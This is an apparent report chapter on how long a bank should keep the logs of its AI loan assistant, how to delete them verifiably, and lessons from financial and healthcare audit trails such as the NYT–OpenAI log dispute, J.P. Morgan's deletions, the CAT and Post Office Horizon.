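The bank will be tempted to add a field to the index after every incident. Income bands, ages and districts would each make some searches quicker, but together they could identify an applicant almost as well as a name. The auditor should therefore ask whether a yes-or-no flag would be enough in place of each new field.

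## How long to keep logs and how to delete them

Each extra day the bank keeps its records adds 10,000 applications to what a thief could take, but it also gives overseers one more day to discover that something went wrong.

### A model of the trade-off

Suppose a log records r people a day, its operator keeps each record for T days, and p is the probability that a thief copies the log in a given year.

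```
People in the log          r × T
Expected exposure a year   p × r × T
Benefit                    share of problems discovered within T days
```

The bank logs r = 10,000 applicants a day. If it keeps full content for 180 days, a breach would expose 1.8 million applicants. Keeping it for 30 days would reduce that to 300,000. Assuming the chance of a breach is p = 2% a year, the expected number of applicants exposed would fall from 36,000 a year to 6,000.

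Each extra day of keeping logs exposes an expected 200 more people a year, however long the logs are already kept. The benefit of an extra day usually shrinks, because fewer problems remain to be found. The table shows two invented cases. In one, half of all problems are found within 90 days, and in the other this takes a year. Both assume that an undiscovered problem has the same chance of being found each day.

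| Retention | People in the log | Expected exposure a year | Problems found in time, if half surface within 90 days | Problems found in time, if half surface within a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 300,000 | 6,000 | 21% | 6% |
| 180 days | 1.8 million | 36,000 | 75% | 29% |
| 1 year | 3.65 million | 73,000 | 94% | 50% |
| 2 years | 7.3 million | 146,000 | Over 99% | 75% |

Storing logs for a second year doubles the exposure. It lets overseers catch another quarter of the problems if problems surface slowly, but almost no new ones if they surface quickly.

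The model leaves out several things that could change the answer. It counts a stolen outcome code and a stolen bank statement as the same loss. It also counts applications rather than people, so someone who applies three times appears three times, although a thief would learn more about that person than about someone who applied once.

The yearly average is misleading too, because a thief usually takes everything at once. An expected 36,000 people affected per year means no theft in 49 years out of 50, and 1.8 million people's data stolen in the other year. Shorter retention reduces the harm from a theft but doesn't make one less likely.

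The model applies only to a thief who copies the log once and leaves. A thief who stays for d days can collect r × (T + d) records. If nobody notices for 100 days, the thief gets 2.8 million applications from a 180-day log and 1.3 million from a 30-day log, so cutting retention to a sixth cuts the loss by only about half. The bank therefore gains most from short retention if it also detects intruders quickly.

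### How long problems stay hidden

The AI incidents of 2025 and 2026 give a rough idea of real delays, although they are not a random sample. After the theft in its late-October breach, Fireworks took about two weeks to confirm which customer data was affected. The thefts in the Dragos study began in mid-July and went unnoticed until Dragos reported them. The gap in Copilot's audit records lasted longer, as Microsoft finished fixing it a year after a researcher disclosed it.

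Lawsuits can take longer still. The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023, and the chats that became evidence went back to December 2022. In May 2025, more than a year after the suit began, the court ordered OpenAI to keep deleted chats.

A six-month log would have covered the Fireworks delay and probably the thefts that Dragos found, but not the start of the Copilot fault or of the Times case. The AI Act's six-month minimum therefore seems reasonable for faults that monitoring or security staff can find themselves. It looks short for discrimination, because a refused applicant can't tell that hundreds of similar people were refused too until someone collects their cases.

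A fault that continues until its discovery is easier to investigate than the model suggests. Suppose the assistant misreads the income of 30 people a day for 300 days before anyone notices. With a 180-day log, the bank can still find out how the fault works and identify the 5,400 most recent victims, but not the other 3,600, who may never learn that they could have had a loan.

The bank can't count on its AI provider to fill such gaps. Microsoft's 180-day default for Copilot audit logs is close to the legal minimum, but Together AI now stores nothing by default for new accounts. OpenAI keeps ChatGPT logs in searchable "30-day tables" before deleting or compressing them, according to a July court filing by News Plaintiffs (2026), the publishers suing it. OpenAI's lawyers told the court that the 30 days also apply to data marked for deletion. A user may therefore think a deleted chat is gone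 while OpenAI can still read it, and an investigator who starts work two months later may find nothing.

### Different periods for different parts of the log

The bank doesn't have to choose one period for everything. Under tiered retention, it deletes the most sensitive parts first and keeps the parts that reveal least for longest. It might use these periods:

| Part of the log | Kept for | Size | What overseers can still do |
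|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypted prompts and answers | 184 days | 147 GB | Find out why the assistant made a particular recommendation |
| Coded records: times, versions, outcomes and flags | 3 years | 110 GB | Find patterns and list the people affected |
| Hourly commitments | 10 years | Under 3 MB, plus signatures | Check a record that someone has saved |

After six months, the bank relies mostly on the middle tier. Suppose it doesn't discover the income fault from case A-58213 until the second year. The bank will have deleted the prompts, but it can still use the flag for mismatched incomes to find the affected applicants and invite them to apply again. To do that, it also needs the separate list that links codes to people, so it must keep that list for three years too.

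Coded records are less helpful when nobody foresaw the problem. They might show that refusals rose in one region after a model update, but not which words in the applications caused the rise. The bank could keep the full text of refusals for longer, because people are most likely to dispute those cases. With about 1,140 refusals a day, keeping their text for two years and the text of other applications for 184 days would put 2.5 million applications at risk, compared with 7.3 million if the bank kept all of them for two years. The bank would also need to keep a random sample of approvals for that long so that investigators could compare them with the refusals.

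Commitments stay useful for ten years only if somebody keeps the records they cover. The bank could send each refused applicant her 20 records, with the 17 KB of membership proofs that link them to a commitment. The bank could then delete its own copy, and an applicant who sued four years later could still prove what the log had contained.

### The New York Times case against OpenAI

In the Times case, a court wanted records that users wanted deleted. The Times and the other publishers argue that OpenAI copied their articles to train its models and that ChatGPT sometimes reproduces the articles for users. ChatGPT's logs could show how often that happens.

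In January 2025 the publishers asked the court to make OpenAI preserve its logs. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang refused to make OpenAI preserve everything, but asked whether it could separate or anonymise the chats that users wanted deleted. OpenAI objected that users had asked for deletion and that many countries' privacy laws gave them a right to it. By May OpenAI still hadn't said whether it would set those chats aside. On 13 May, *Order* (Wang, 2025) directed it to "preserve and segregate" all output data that it would otherwise delete from then on, even if a user requested the deletion or a privacy law required it.

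OpenAI called this an "unprecedented" privacy violation that would set a dangerous precedent, according to Law360's *OpenAI* (2025). District Judge Sidney Stein rejected its challenge in June. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reports that he reasoned that some users may delete chats because they are using ChatGPT to infringe copyright. That is possible, but people also delete chats about their health, their marriage or their employer. His reasoning seems a better argument for preserving a sample of deleted chats than for preserving all of them.

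The order to keep newly deleted chats did not last. OpenAI says in *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* that it fought the demand and restored users' control over their chats.

The two sides then disputed how many of the remaining chats the publishers could read. OpenAI says the publishers first demanded 1.4 billion. The publishers say they requested 120 million, which OpenAI resisted partly because of the technical burden. They settled on 20 million, which OpenAI would strip of identifying details. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025) describes these chats as a random sample from December 2022 to November 2024.

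OpenAI then asked to hand over only the relevant conversations, arguing that the rest belonged to people uninvolved in the lawsuit. In a letter to the court, News Plaintiffs (2025) called the privacy concern "simply a pretext" for withholding evidence. OpenAI's objection has some merit, since redaction software misses details and nobody had asked these users for permission. But if OpenAI alone chose the relevant chats, the publishers couldn't check what it had left out or calculate how often copying occurred.

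Wang ordered OpenAI to produce the whole sample, and Stein upheld her decision on 5 January 2026, according to National Law Review's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026). OpenAI had delivered the logs in December, after an AI tool had made more than 19 billion redactions, about a thousand per conversation. Wang called the result "unusable", and OpenAI supplied a version with fewer redactions in late January.

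In March, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs. They predate OpenAI's filter to stop ChatGPT from reproducing protected text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026), a blog about AI copyright cases, quotes her instructing the two sides to agree on how to de-identify these logs as well.

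### What the missing chats could change

In July 2026 the publishers asked the court to punish OpenAI over missing records. They allege that OpenAI deleted billions of ChatGPT conversations after the Times sued, that deletions continued after the May 2025 order, and that it destroyed nearly all logs from its API, the service through which other companies use its models. They also allege that OpenAI made tens of billions of chats unsearchable by compressing them, while telling the court that it had no way to search its logs for the publishers' articles. They say a witness later revealed that OpenAI already had tools to do this.

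The publishers want the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the 20 million chats and to find that the full logs would have shown substantial copying. OpenAI replied in August that the publishers were trying to "rewrite history" and avoid having to prove their case (MLex, *OpenAI says news outlets' sanctions motion seeks to 'rewrite history'*, 2026).

OpenAI now uses the sample in its defence. PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026) summarises an October brief in which OpenAI says its expert found only 24 verbatim reproductions in the 20 million chats, or about one in 830,000.

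The publishers say that OpenAI had to replace more than a million of the chats chosen for the sample because it had deleted the originals. Those originals would have needed about 20 times as many reproductions per chat as the rest of the sample to double the count of 24. This seems unlikely if OpenAI deleted chats without regard to their content. The publishers also argue that the replacements left the sample with too few conversations in which ChatGPT had fetched articles from the web. The law firm Anderson Kill points out that the sample also leaves out every chat that a user had already deleted or marked as temporary. The sample therefore can't be used to test Stein's idea that people delete the chats in which they infringe copyright.

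The underlying question of whether training on the articles was lawful is now before Stein. Both sides have asked him to decide it without a trial, and on 6 November he accepted 56 briefs from outside groups (Hendrix, 2026, *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*).

The bank could face a similar order, known as a litigation hold, which suspends normal deletion. If it can't tell which records matter, it may have to keep all of them. A year-long hold on everything would increase its log from 1.8 million applications to about 5.4 million. With the searchable index, the bank could propose a much narrower hold to the court, such as one covering every refusal in March that carried the income flag. It could also record how many records it deletes each day and under which rule. Such counts from OpenAI would have let its critics argue about what the deleted chats contained without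 also arguing about how many there were.

### Deleting records by destroying their keys

The GDPR allows organisations to keep personal data in identifiable form only as long as they need it for its purpose. People can ask for their data to be erased, but that right doesn't apply while another law requires the organisation to keep the data. The bank can therefore refuse to erase a loan record during the six months for which the AI Act requires the bank to keep it. After that, the bank needs another legal reason to keep the record.

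The bank can delete the text of a record and still have a log from which nobody can remove anything unnoticed, because hash chains and trees need only the hash of each record. It is harder to delete every copy of the text, including those on backup tapes and in the auditor's files.

Destroying a key makes every copy of the text it protects unreadable, even a copy on a lost tape. The bank already splits its master key among itself, its auditor and the regulator. If the three key-holders create a new master key every day, they can delete each day's text 184 days later by destroying their shares of that day's key. Any two of the three shares can recover the key, so at least two key-holders must destroy theirs.

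Before that happens, the bank must preserve any records under a litigation hold by re-encrypting their record keys with a separate key. It also needs a way to delete a single record early, such as a medical letter that should never have been logged. It can do this by deleting that record's encrypted key, but only if it stores those keys apart from the text and knows where all their copies are.

A forgotten copy of a key can undo the deletion. If the regulator's key shares end up in a five-year backup and the auditor's stay on an old laptop, someone could combine the shares and read the records again. Screenshots and unencrypted debugging copies would also remain readable after the key is destroyed.

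Geambasu, Kohno and colleagues add in *Vanish* that a court can order people to hand over their keys. They considered having outside parties hold the keys and destroy them on schedule, but worried that users wouldn't trust those parties. Their system instead splits each key among computers in a public file-sharing network with more than a million members. The pieces disappear as those computers leave the network or clear out old data, without anyone having to delete them.

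Vanish suits private messages better than audit logs. Its basic version keeps keys for eight hours, and it is designed for users who would rather lose a message early than let somebody else read it. The bank can't risk losing evidence early when it must keep that evidence for six months. Named key-holders are safer for the bank, because a court can question them about what they destroyed and when.

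### Proving that only expired records are gone

By day 185, the bank will have deleted its records from the first day. If an auditor asks for one, the bank needs a way to show that it deleted the record on schedule and not to hide a fault. Crosby and Wallach describe a method for this, which they call safe deletion.

The bank gives each record a deletion date when writing it. Each branch of the history tree stores the latest deletion date among the records beneath it, and the hashes cover these dates as well as the text. In this example, r0, r1 and r2 are the hashes of records from 4 March, and r3 is the hash of one from 9 March.

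```
                    9 Sept
                /            \
          4 Sept              9 Sept
         /      \            /      \
       r0        r1        r2        r3
    4 Sept    4 Sept    4 Sept    9 Sept
```

On 5 September the bank deletes the first three records. It replaces the left-hand branch with a stub containing only the branch's hash and its date, 4 September. Record 2 gets its own stub because the bank has to keep the neighbouring record.

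If the auditor asks for record 1, the bank sends the left-hand stub and the other hashes and dates needed to recompute the top hash. The recomputed hash matches the commitment, and the date on the stub shows that everything beneath it had expired. If the bank had also deleted record 3, the date on that stub would be 9 September, which would show that the deletion was early. Changing the date to 4 September would change the top hash.

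The leftover stubs take up little space. Crosby and Wallach tested safe deletion on a log of four million events by keeping only the events from one computer. The deletion took 14 seconds and removed 98% of the events and 95% of the tree. The method leaves the fewest stubs when the remaining records are next to each other, as the bank's are because it deletes its oldest records first.

Auditors have to do some of their checks before the deletion. Once the bank has removed a branch, it can't produce proofs for the commitments it issued while adding the records in that branch. An auditor who had saved an hourly commitment from 4 March but never compared it with a later one could no longer do so. The nightly consistency checks avoid this problem.

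Auditors need a separate check for litigation holds, because the bank fixes each record's deletion date when it writes the record. If a court ordered the bank in July to keep record 1, the tree would still show 4 September as the deletion date, and the proof would make an illegal deletion look proper. The bank should add each hold to the log as a new record, and the auditor should compare deletions with the holds.

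### Whether a leftover hash is personal data

A stub for one record might still reveal something about an applicant. Under the GDPR, data is personal if someone could identify the person by means they are reasonably likely to use. A plain hash of a short record probably meets that test, because someone could recover the contents by hashing guesses until one matches. Deleting the text but keeping such a hash would therefore not fully erase the record.

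The risk is much lower if the hash includes a long random value that the bank destroys along with the text. A stub that covers a whole day is safer still, because anyone trying to match it would have to guess all 200,000 of that day's records at once. The bank has a good argument that neither the hash nor the stub is still personal data, provided it has kept no copy of the random values and no list linking the stub to a name. It should get its data protection authority's opinion before building the log, since it can't easily remove hashes from the tree afterwards.

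Safe deletion proves that the bank removed nothing too early, but no proof can show that it removed everything on time, because a secret copy leaves no trace in the tree. The auditor can inspect backups and supplier contracts, and can monitor the canary addresses in the bank's invented applications. If one of those addresses receives its first message a year after the record expired, the auditor has reason to suspect that a copy survived, either at the bank or with a thief who took it earlier.

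## Lessons from financial record-keeping

Financial firms have been required for much longer than AI developers to keep records that their own staff might want to alter. Their experience shows what happens to locks, deletion programs and coded identities after years of use, and how courts treat the resulting records.

### Write-once storage or a trail of changes

Rule 17a-4 of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires broker-dealers, which trade securities for customers or for themselves, to preserve records of their business. From 1997, firms that kept these records electronically had to use write-once storage. The SEC had CDs and DVDs in mind, but it later accepted software that had the same effect.

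An amendment by the SEC (2022) gave firms a second option from January 2023. They may now let staff change or delete a record, provided the system can recreate the original. The system must keep an audit trail that includes:

- every change to the record and every deletion
- the date and time of each action that created, changed or deleted it
- the identity of the person responsible, if there was one
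- anything else needed to show that the record is authentic and to recreate the original.

Suppose the bank corrects the customer's income in its database from 31,200 to 36,600 after the complaint in case A-58213. With write-once storage, the bank would keep the old record and add a new one. It could instead overwrite the figure if it kept an audit trail, which would record the original figure, who changed it and when. An investigator could use either method's records to work out what the assistant had retrieved in March.

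The SEC made the change because many brokers were running write-once systems only to satisfy the rule. Their working databases changed with every trade, while the write-once copies were snapshots and hard to search. SEC staff usually asked for records from the working databases, and turned to the write-once copies only when they suspected someone had altered a record.

Trade associations wanted a looser rule that required only "appropriate systems and controls". The SEC refused because that standard has no specific result to test. Under either of the SEC's options, an examiner can ask for the original version of a record and see whether the firm produces it. The EU AI Act's logging articles contain no such test, and regulators could adopt this one without prescribing any technology.

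Other parts of the rule suit AI less well. The audit trail covers only final records, so a broker must preserve its daily list of trades but not earlier versions from that day. With an AI system, an earlier version may be the important evidence. If the loan assistant first recommended approval and then changed its answer before the officer saw it, an investigator would want both answers.

The rule also requires the audit trail to identify who made a change only if a person made it, because brokers' software makes many changes automatically. If an AI agent edited a customer's recorded income, the trail could comply without identifying anyone. The bank should record the agent, its version and the event that led to the edit.

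None of the four items requires anyone outside the firm to hold evidence, so an administrator who controls both the database and its audit trail might be able to rewrite both. The audit-trail option therefore makes most sense for databases that staff have to update. Nobody has a good reason to edit the log of what an AI system did, so locking it has little downside.

### The lock that J.P. Morgan didn't have

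In June 2023 the SEC fined J.P. Morgan Securities, the broker-dealer arm of JPMorgan Chase, $4 million for permanently deleting about 47 million emails and other messages. The messages came from about 8,700 mailboxes and dated from 1 January to 23 April 2018, according to a case database at NYU.

In 2016, JPMorgan began a project to remove messages it no longer had to keep, with some of the material dating back to the 1970s and 1980s, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC fines JPMorgan $4 million for deleting electronic communications* (2023). But PLANADVISER's *J.P. Morgan Fined $4M for Recordkeeping and Outsourcing Failures* reports that in 2019 employees also deleted messages from early 2018, which the firm had to keep for 36 months.

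The firm believed these messages couldn't be permanently deleted because its archiving company had stated in writing that it had coded them for preservation. But the archiving company had not applied the code to messages in the "Chase" email domain, according to a law firm's summary on JD Supra.

The loss of 47 million records left J.P. Morgan unable to produce documents for eight SEC investigations and four by other regulators. Financial Planning's *JPMorgan mistakenly deleted 47 million records, SEC alleges* quotes the SEC's order, which called the effect on those investigations "unknown – and unknowable". J.P. Morgan settled without admitting or denying the findings, and later applied its own retention coding.

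The firm could have discovered the problem by trying to delete one test message in each email domain. Testing only one domain might have missed it, because a message in a properly coded domain would have survived. The bank should therefore try to delete an invented record from each of its stores every night, and alert the auditor if any attempt succeeds. The amended Rule 17a-4 requires systems to automatically verify their processes for storing and retaining records, and that verification could reasonably include a test like this.

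The bank's deletion program should also default to keeping any record that has no deletion date and reporting it to staff. At J.P. Morgan, a message without a retention code could be deleted. Some records would be kept too long under the safer default, but the bank can delete them later.

This lesson applies strongly to AI logs because they are often spread over several stores. The bank has coded records, encrypted text, keys and an index. A new model or supplier could add another store that nobody remembers to lock.

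Securing an archive doesn't protect records that never reach it. In late 2021 J.P. Morgan's broker-dealer agreed to pay $125 million for failing to preserve text messages and other communications from January 2018 to November 2020, according to NBC Chicago. Employees had sent many of them from personal phones. A loan officer who pastes an application into a public chatbot creates a similar gap, because the conversation doesn't pass through the bank's harness.

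### Investors' names in the Consolidated Audit Trail

US share trading is spread across many exchanges and brokers, so regulators once had to combine several incomplete data sources to follow one order. In 2012 the SEC told the exchanges and the brokers' self-regulatory body to build a single database, the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT). It records when a broker receives, routes, changes, cancels or completes an order. A shared identifier links these events, much as an application number links the bank's 20 records.

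The SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026) reports that the CAT took in 154 trillion events in 2024, compared with the 14.6 trillion a year that its designers had expected. Its initial budget for 2025 was $248 million, more than four times the SEC's 2016 estimate of annual costs.

The dispute over privacy arose because regulators also wanted to know who was trading. The original plan called for customers' names, addresses, dates of birth and social security numbers. The SEC has since removed these in stages.

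| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| March 2020 | Brokers no longer have to report social security numbers, full dates of birth or account numbers |
| February 2025 | They no longer have to report names, addresses and birth years for most US individuals |
| January 2026 | The February exemption becomes permanent and covers foreigners and companies too. The CAT's operator must delete the customer details it already holds |
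| March 2026 | The operator may delete all data more than three years old |

The SEC took the 2025 step because attackers had become more sophisticated and could use stolen details to impersonate an investor and get into an account, according to Markets Media's *SEC Removes Personally Identifiable Information from CAT* (2025). The deletion of old data had more to do with money and was part of a package that the SEC expected to save $50 million to $70 million a year compared with the 2025 budget, according to Markets Media's *SEC Deletes CAT Data Older than Three Years* (2026).

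Regulators can still follow one investor across brokers by using a customer code. The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving an Amendment* (2026) describes how the CAT creates it:

1. The broker transforms the customer's social security number into another value.
2. It sends that value to an isolated part of the CAT, separately from other customer information.
3. The isolated system transforms the value again to produce the code, which the broker never learns.
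4. The CAT links the code to the customer's orders.

A regulator who wants a name has to ask a broker that reported one of the customer's accounts. Regulators request much of this information through an older system called electronic blue sheets, and brokers have ten business days to reply. If the bank took that long to identify people affected by a fault, its assistant would handle about 140,000 more applications in the meantime. The delay probably matters less in a market investigation into past trades.

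The Financial Information Forum, an industry group, warned that someone could reverse the first transformation by hashing all one billion possible social security numbers, the same attack that threatens the bank's identity numbers. The group asked the operator to stop keeping the transformed values.

The exchanges replied that without those values the CAT couldn't check whether a customer already had a code, and would issue a new one each time. They also pointed out that the values are in an isolated database that only a few staff can enter, and only temporarily. The SEC agreed.

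Their reply explains why the CAT needs the values but doesn't make the values harder to reverse. A secret key would make them harder to reverse, but every broker has to turn the same number into the same value, so they would all need the same key, and a key shared that widely would be hard to keep secret. The bank can protect its key more easily because it can keep the key inside one hashing service.

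Opinions also differ on whether the final code is personal data. The New York Stock Exchange argued that the codes contain no identifying information and "therefore pose no cybersecurity or privacy risk". SIFMA, a trade association for securities firms, said its members worried that once a regulator had linked a name to a code, the regulator could follow that person's trading indefinitely, even without evidence of wrongdoing. SIFMA's members have the stronger argument, since a code that regulators can link to a person is private only until they do. The SEC relies on access rules and logging to prevent misuse.

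The American Securities Association, the CAT's most persistent critic, wants to abolish the customer codes too. *Sensitive-data lapse at SEC intensifies calls to strip CAT* (Randall, 2026) reports that the association pointed to an SEC employee who opened an enforcement file at home without permission and let her adult son see it. He posted a screenshot on X. The file was in a different system, so the incident doesn't show a flaw in the CAT. But the CAT must support at least 3,000 users at once, and removing names limits what any of them could reveal in a screenshot.

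Regulators' systems still contain some names, and according to the Financial Information Forum, blue-sheet data still includes social security numbers in readable form. Moving names out of the CAT helps because regulators receive them for particular requests instead of holding everyone's in one place.

On 20 November 2026 the SEC proposed to take over the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) from the exchanges and pay for it with money from Congress. Brokers and exchanges would report substantially the same trading data directly to the SEC. SEC chairman Paul Atkins said the change would make the system "accountable in its governance and disciplined in its costs" (Randall, *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs*, 2026). The American Securities Association welcomed the plan and called the CAT "a honeypot of sensitive investor information". The public can comment until 25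 January 2027 (Legis1, *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data*, 2026). If the plan goes ahead, the SEC will own a database that its staff search, so someone outside the agency should check those searches.

Personal details would be much harder to remove from a central database of banks' AI logs than from the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT), the US database of stock and options trades. The CAT keeps names and addresses in their own fields, so its operator can delete them and leave the trades intact. In an AI log, an applicant's prompt may mention her employer, illness and landlord in one sentence. It therefore seems better for each bank to keep the text of its logs and give the regulator hashes, which would let it check whether the text had been changed. The regulator could then request the records of particular cases.

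### Post Office Horizon

A regulator or court that receives such records still has to decide whether to believe them. UK courts convicted hundreds of subpostmasters, who ran local post offices, in cases that relied on data from the Post Office's accounting system, Horizon. The system, supplied by Fujitsu, recorded each branch's transactions and calculated how much cash the branch should have. If the branch had less, the Post Office generally held the subpostmaster responsible, and it prosecuted many subpostmasters for theft or false accounting.

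In 2019 the High Court judge Peter Fraser ruled in *Bates v Post Office* that faults in Horizon had caused false shortfalls in branch accounts. He also found that Fujitsu staff could change those accounts remotely. In the older version of Horizon, they could add transactions that looked as if the subpostmaster had made them. The Post Office had denied for years that such access was possible.

Fujitsu kept an audit archive of Horizon's branch transactions, and the Post Office could request extracts from it. Subpostmasters couldn't search the archive themselves, and the Post Office often relied on simpler management reports instead. For years, Fujitsu recorded when its users with the most system access logged on and off but not what they changed.

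Even a perfectly sealed archive would have preserved false entries. In 2013 a Post Office analyst, Helen Rose, examined a transaction that Horizon itself had reversed after a connection problem. In the data that the Post Office normally used, the subpostmaster appeared to have reversed it. The writer field in the bank's log therefore has to distinguish an officer's action from one that software took under the officer's name.

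English law made computer records difficult to challenge. Until 2000, prosecutors who relied on a computer record had to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament abolished that requirement, and courts went back to presuming that a computer was working unless there was evidence otherwise. Subpostmasters needed Fujitsu's fault records to rebut the presumption, but the Post Office failed to disclose important evidence about Horizon's reliability.

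The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, and Parliament overturned hundreds more by law in 2024. In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on whether to change the presumption for criminal cases.

An applicant who disputes the bank's log would be in a similar position, because the bank holds the log, the harness's code and the list of known faults. Courts should therefore require more than the log. They could order the bank to disclose known faults in the harness, everyone who was able to write to the log, and any independent record, such as the credit agency's. Presuming that the system worked would also prove less about whether the output was right than it did with Horizon, because a language model can give a bad recommendation while all of its software runs as designed, whereas an accounting program that adds up wrongly is faulty.

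### Card details that nobody may keep

The card industry bans the storage of some sensitive data. In 2005 CardSystems Solutions, a US company that processed card payments for shops, disclosed a breach that exposed up to 40 million card accounts. The company kept a file, in effect a debugging log, to study why some transactions had failed. Thieves got into its network and copied records from the file, which held card data that the company should have discarded.

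The payment card industry's security standard, PCI DSS, forbids companies that accept or process cards from keeping three things, even in encrypted form, after the card issuer has approved or refused a payment: the full contents of the magnetic stripe or its equivalent on the chip, the short security code printed on the card, and the PIN. The ban covers debugging and error logs as well as payment databases. Companies may store the card number if they make it unreadable, for example by encrypting it.

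A ban like this is easier to check than a general duty to keep no more data than necessary, because an auditor who finds one PIN has found a violation. The bank could adopt a similar list for its AI log, covering PINs, card security codes, passwords and API keys. Investigators don't need the actual password to understand why the assistant recommended refusing a loan.

Enforcing the ban is harder in a chat than in a payment form, where the security code has its own box. If an applicant types "my code is 482", software may not recognise those three digits as a card code. The bank should tell applicants not to enter such details and filter what it can before the harness writes the record to a locked log.

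## Lessons from healthcare access logs

The card industry can ban companies from storing PINs, but hospitals have to store diagnoses, and thousands of staff may need to read them at short notice. So hospitals tend to give staff wide access to patient records and rely on logs to identify anyone who abuses that access. The bank has the same problem on a smaller scale with the people allowed to read its AI log.

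### What a hospital log records

An entry in a hospital access log is usually very short. Fabbri and LeFevre (2011), in *Explanation-Based Auditing*, studied the log of CareWeb, a patient-record system at the University of Michigan Health System. It had four main fields, so an entry might look like this:

```
{
  "time":     "2026-03-04T10:16:57Z",
  "user":     "nurse-204",
  "patient":  "P-77120",
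  "action":   "viewed lab reports"
}
```

The entry contains neither the lab results nor the nurse's reason for looking at them. CareWeb logged about 4.5 million accesses in one week. At 100 bytes each, six years of such entries would take up about 141 GB, roughly the size of the bank's AI log for 180 days.

Even a log this bare can reveal an illness. *Healthcare Policy Compliance* (2023) points out that anyone who sees that a specialist opened a patient's record can conclude that the specialist is treating the patient. If a cancer specialist opens the same record every three weeks, a thief could probably guess the diagnosis without seeing the lab results. Leaving out the content makes a stolen log less harmful, but hospitals still have to protect the log.

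### What US rules require

The main US requirements come from the Security Rule under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA). The rule applies to most healthcare providers, to health insurers and to companies that handle patient data for them. They must record and examine activity in any system that contains electronic patient data, a requirement called "audit controls". They must also regularly review records such as audit logs and access reports, according to Bricker Graydon's *HIPAA Security Regulations*.

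The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which enforces the rule, acknowledges in its guidance *Understanding the Importance of Audit Controls* (2017) that the rule doesn't specify what a log should contain or how often somebody should review it. Each organisation has to decide both based on its own risks.

The rule also requires organisations to keep documents such as policies and assessments for six years. Compliance advisers disagree about whether this covers the raw logs. Petronella Tech's *HIPAA Security Rule* reports that most organisations keep their logs for six years too, to defend themselves later. D3Rx's *HIPAA Audit Controls Standard (45 CFR 164.312(b))* finds that the rule sets no retention period for logs.

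D3Rx's reading seems better. In January 2025, HHS's *HIPAA Security Rule to Strengthen the Cybersecurity of Electronic Protected Health Information* (2025) proposed revising the rule so that organisations would keep each type of log for a "reasonable and appropriate" time. That would be odd if they already had to keep every log for six years. A written report of a log review is more likely than the log itself to count as a document the hospital must keep.

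The proposal would also make the logging duties much more specific. Organisations would have to record all activity in the relevant systems in real time, monitor it for signs of unauthorised access and alert staff. They would have to document their log reviews and give every user and "technology asset" a unique identifier. An AI agent that opens patient records would probably count as a technology asset, so its accesses could no longer appear under a doctor's name.

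None of this is law yet. *Final action on HIPAA Security Rule modifications now projected for July 2027* (Higgins and Hafkey, 2026) reports that the US government has moved its projected date for a final decision from May 2026 to July 2027 and now lists the revision as a "long-term action". The current rule stays in effect in the meantime, according to HHS's *HIPAA Security Rule Notice of Proposed Rulemaking to Strengthen Cybersecurity*.

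### A year of daily logins at Memorial

Memorial Healthcare System runs six hospitals in South Florida. From April 2011 to April 2012, somebody used the login of a former employee of an affiliated doctor's office to open Memorial's patient records every day, and nobody at Memorial noticed. The breach affected 80,000 people, an average of about 220 a day.

In February 2017 Memorial paid $5.5 million to settle the case. According to HHS's *$5.5 million HIPAA settlement shines light on the importance of audit controls* (2017), Memorial had failed to review its activity records regularly, although its risk analyses had repeatedly identified this problem between 2007 and 2012. The case involved the names, dates of birth and social security numbers of 115,143 people, a count that includes accesses by Memorial's own employees. Insurance Journal's *Florida Hospital Company Reaches $5.5M Settlement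 Over Stolen Patient Info* (2017) reports that two employees had stolen patient information as part of a plan to file false tax returns.

A simple nightly comparison of the users in the log against a list of current staff would have caught the former employee's login at Memorial, provided the doctor's office kept that list up to date. HHS's proposed revision would address that dependence on the office by requiring it to tell Memorial within 24 hours when an employee's access ends.

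The bank has the same weakness wherever outsiders can read its AI log. If an employee of its audit firm resigns, the firm knows immediately but the bank may not. The bank should therefore get a current list of authorised readers from each outside firm every day and block anyone no longer on it.

Memorial also shows why an organisation might keep access logs longer than the law requires. The settlement came nearly five years after the logins stopped. A hospital that had deleted its access logs after one year would have struggled to work out which patients to notify, or to defend itself against an exaggerated claim.

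### Emergency access

Hospitals can't prevent snooping just by locking records. An unconscious patient may arrive at a hospital where no doctor has permission to open her file, and Bricker Graydon notes that the Security Rule requires procedures for emergency access. Many hospitals use a "break-glass" system, named after the glass cover on a fire alarm. Staff can open a restricted record by giving a reason, and the hospital may review the access later.

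*To Warn or Not to Warn* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2019) describes a warning system that Vanderbilt University Medical Center introduced in 2018 only for the records of patients such as celebrities and public figures. Anyone who tries to open one of these records sees a warning and has to type a justification before continuing.

A much broader version was in use in Norway. *Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice* cites a study there in which staff used self-authorised access to open about half of 100,000 patient records. The 12,298 people who did so made up about 45% of all users. An emergency procedure that nearly half of the staff use has become an ordinary way to open a record. A reviewer can't treat each use as suspicious, so a snooper who gives a plausible reason is unlikely to stand out. The figures don't show how many of these staff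 were snooping, and the high numbers may also mean that the normal permissions were too strict for their work.

The bank could use break-glass access when it can't reach two of its three key-holders. An investigator would give a reason and open one application, and the auditor would be alerted immediately. The service that holds the emergency key should open only a few applications a day, to limit what a thief could do with the key. If investigators often reach that limit, the bank should add key-holders rather than raise the limit.

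### Explaining accesses automatically

Most accesses to hospital records are legitimate, so reviewers need a quick way to set those aside. Fabbri and LeFevre observed that the hospital's database often already contains the reason for an access. If a patient, Alice, had an appointment with Dr Dave, that explains why he opened her record. If Nurse Nick works with Dr Dave, the appointment also explains Nick's access. Fabbri and LeFevre's software searched for such links between a patient and an employee, and treated an access as explained if it found one.

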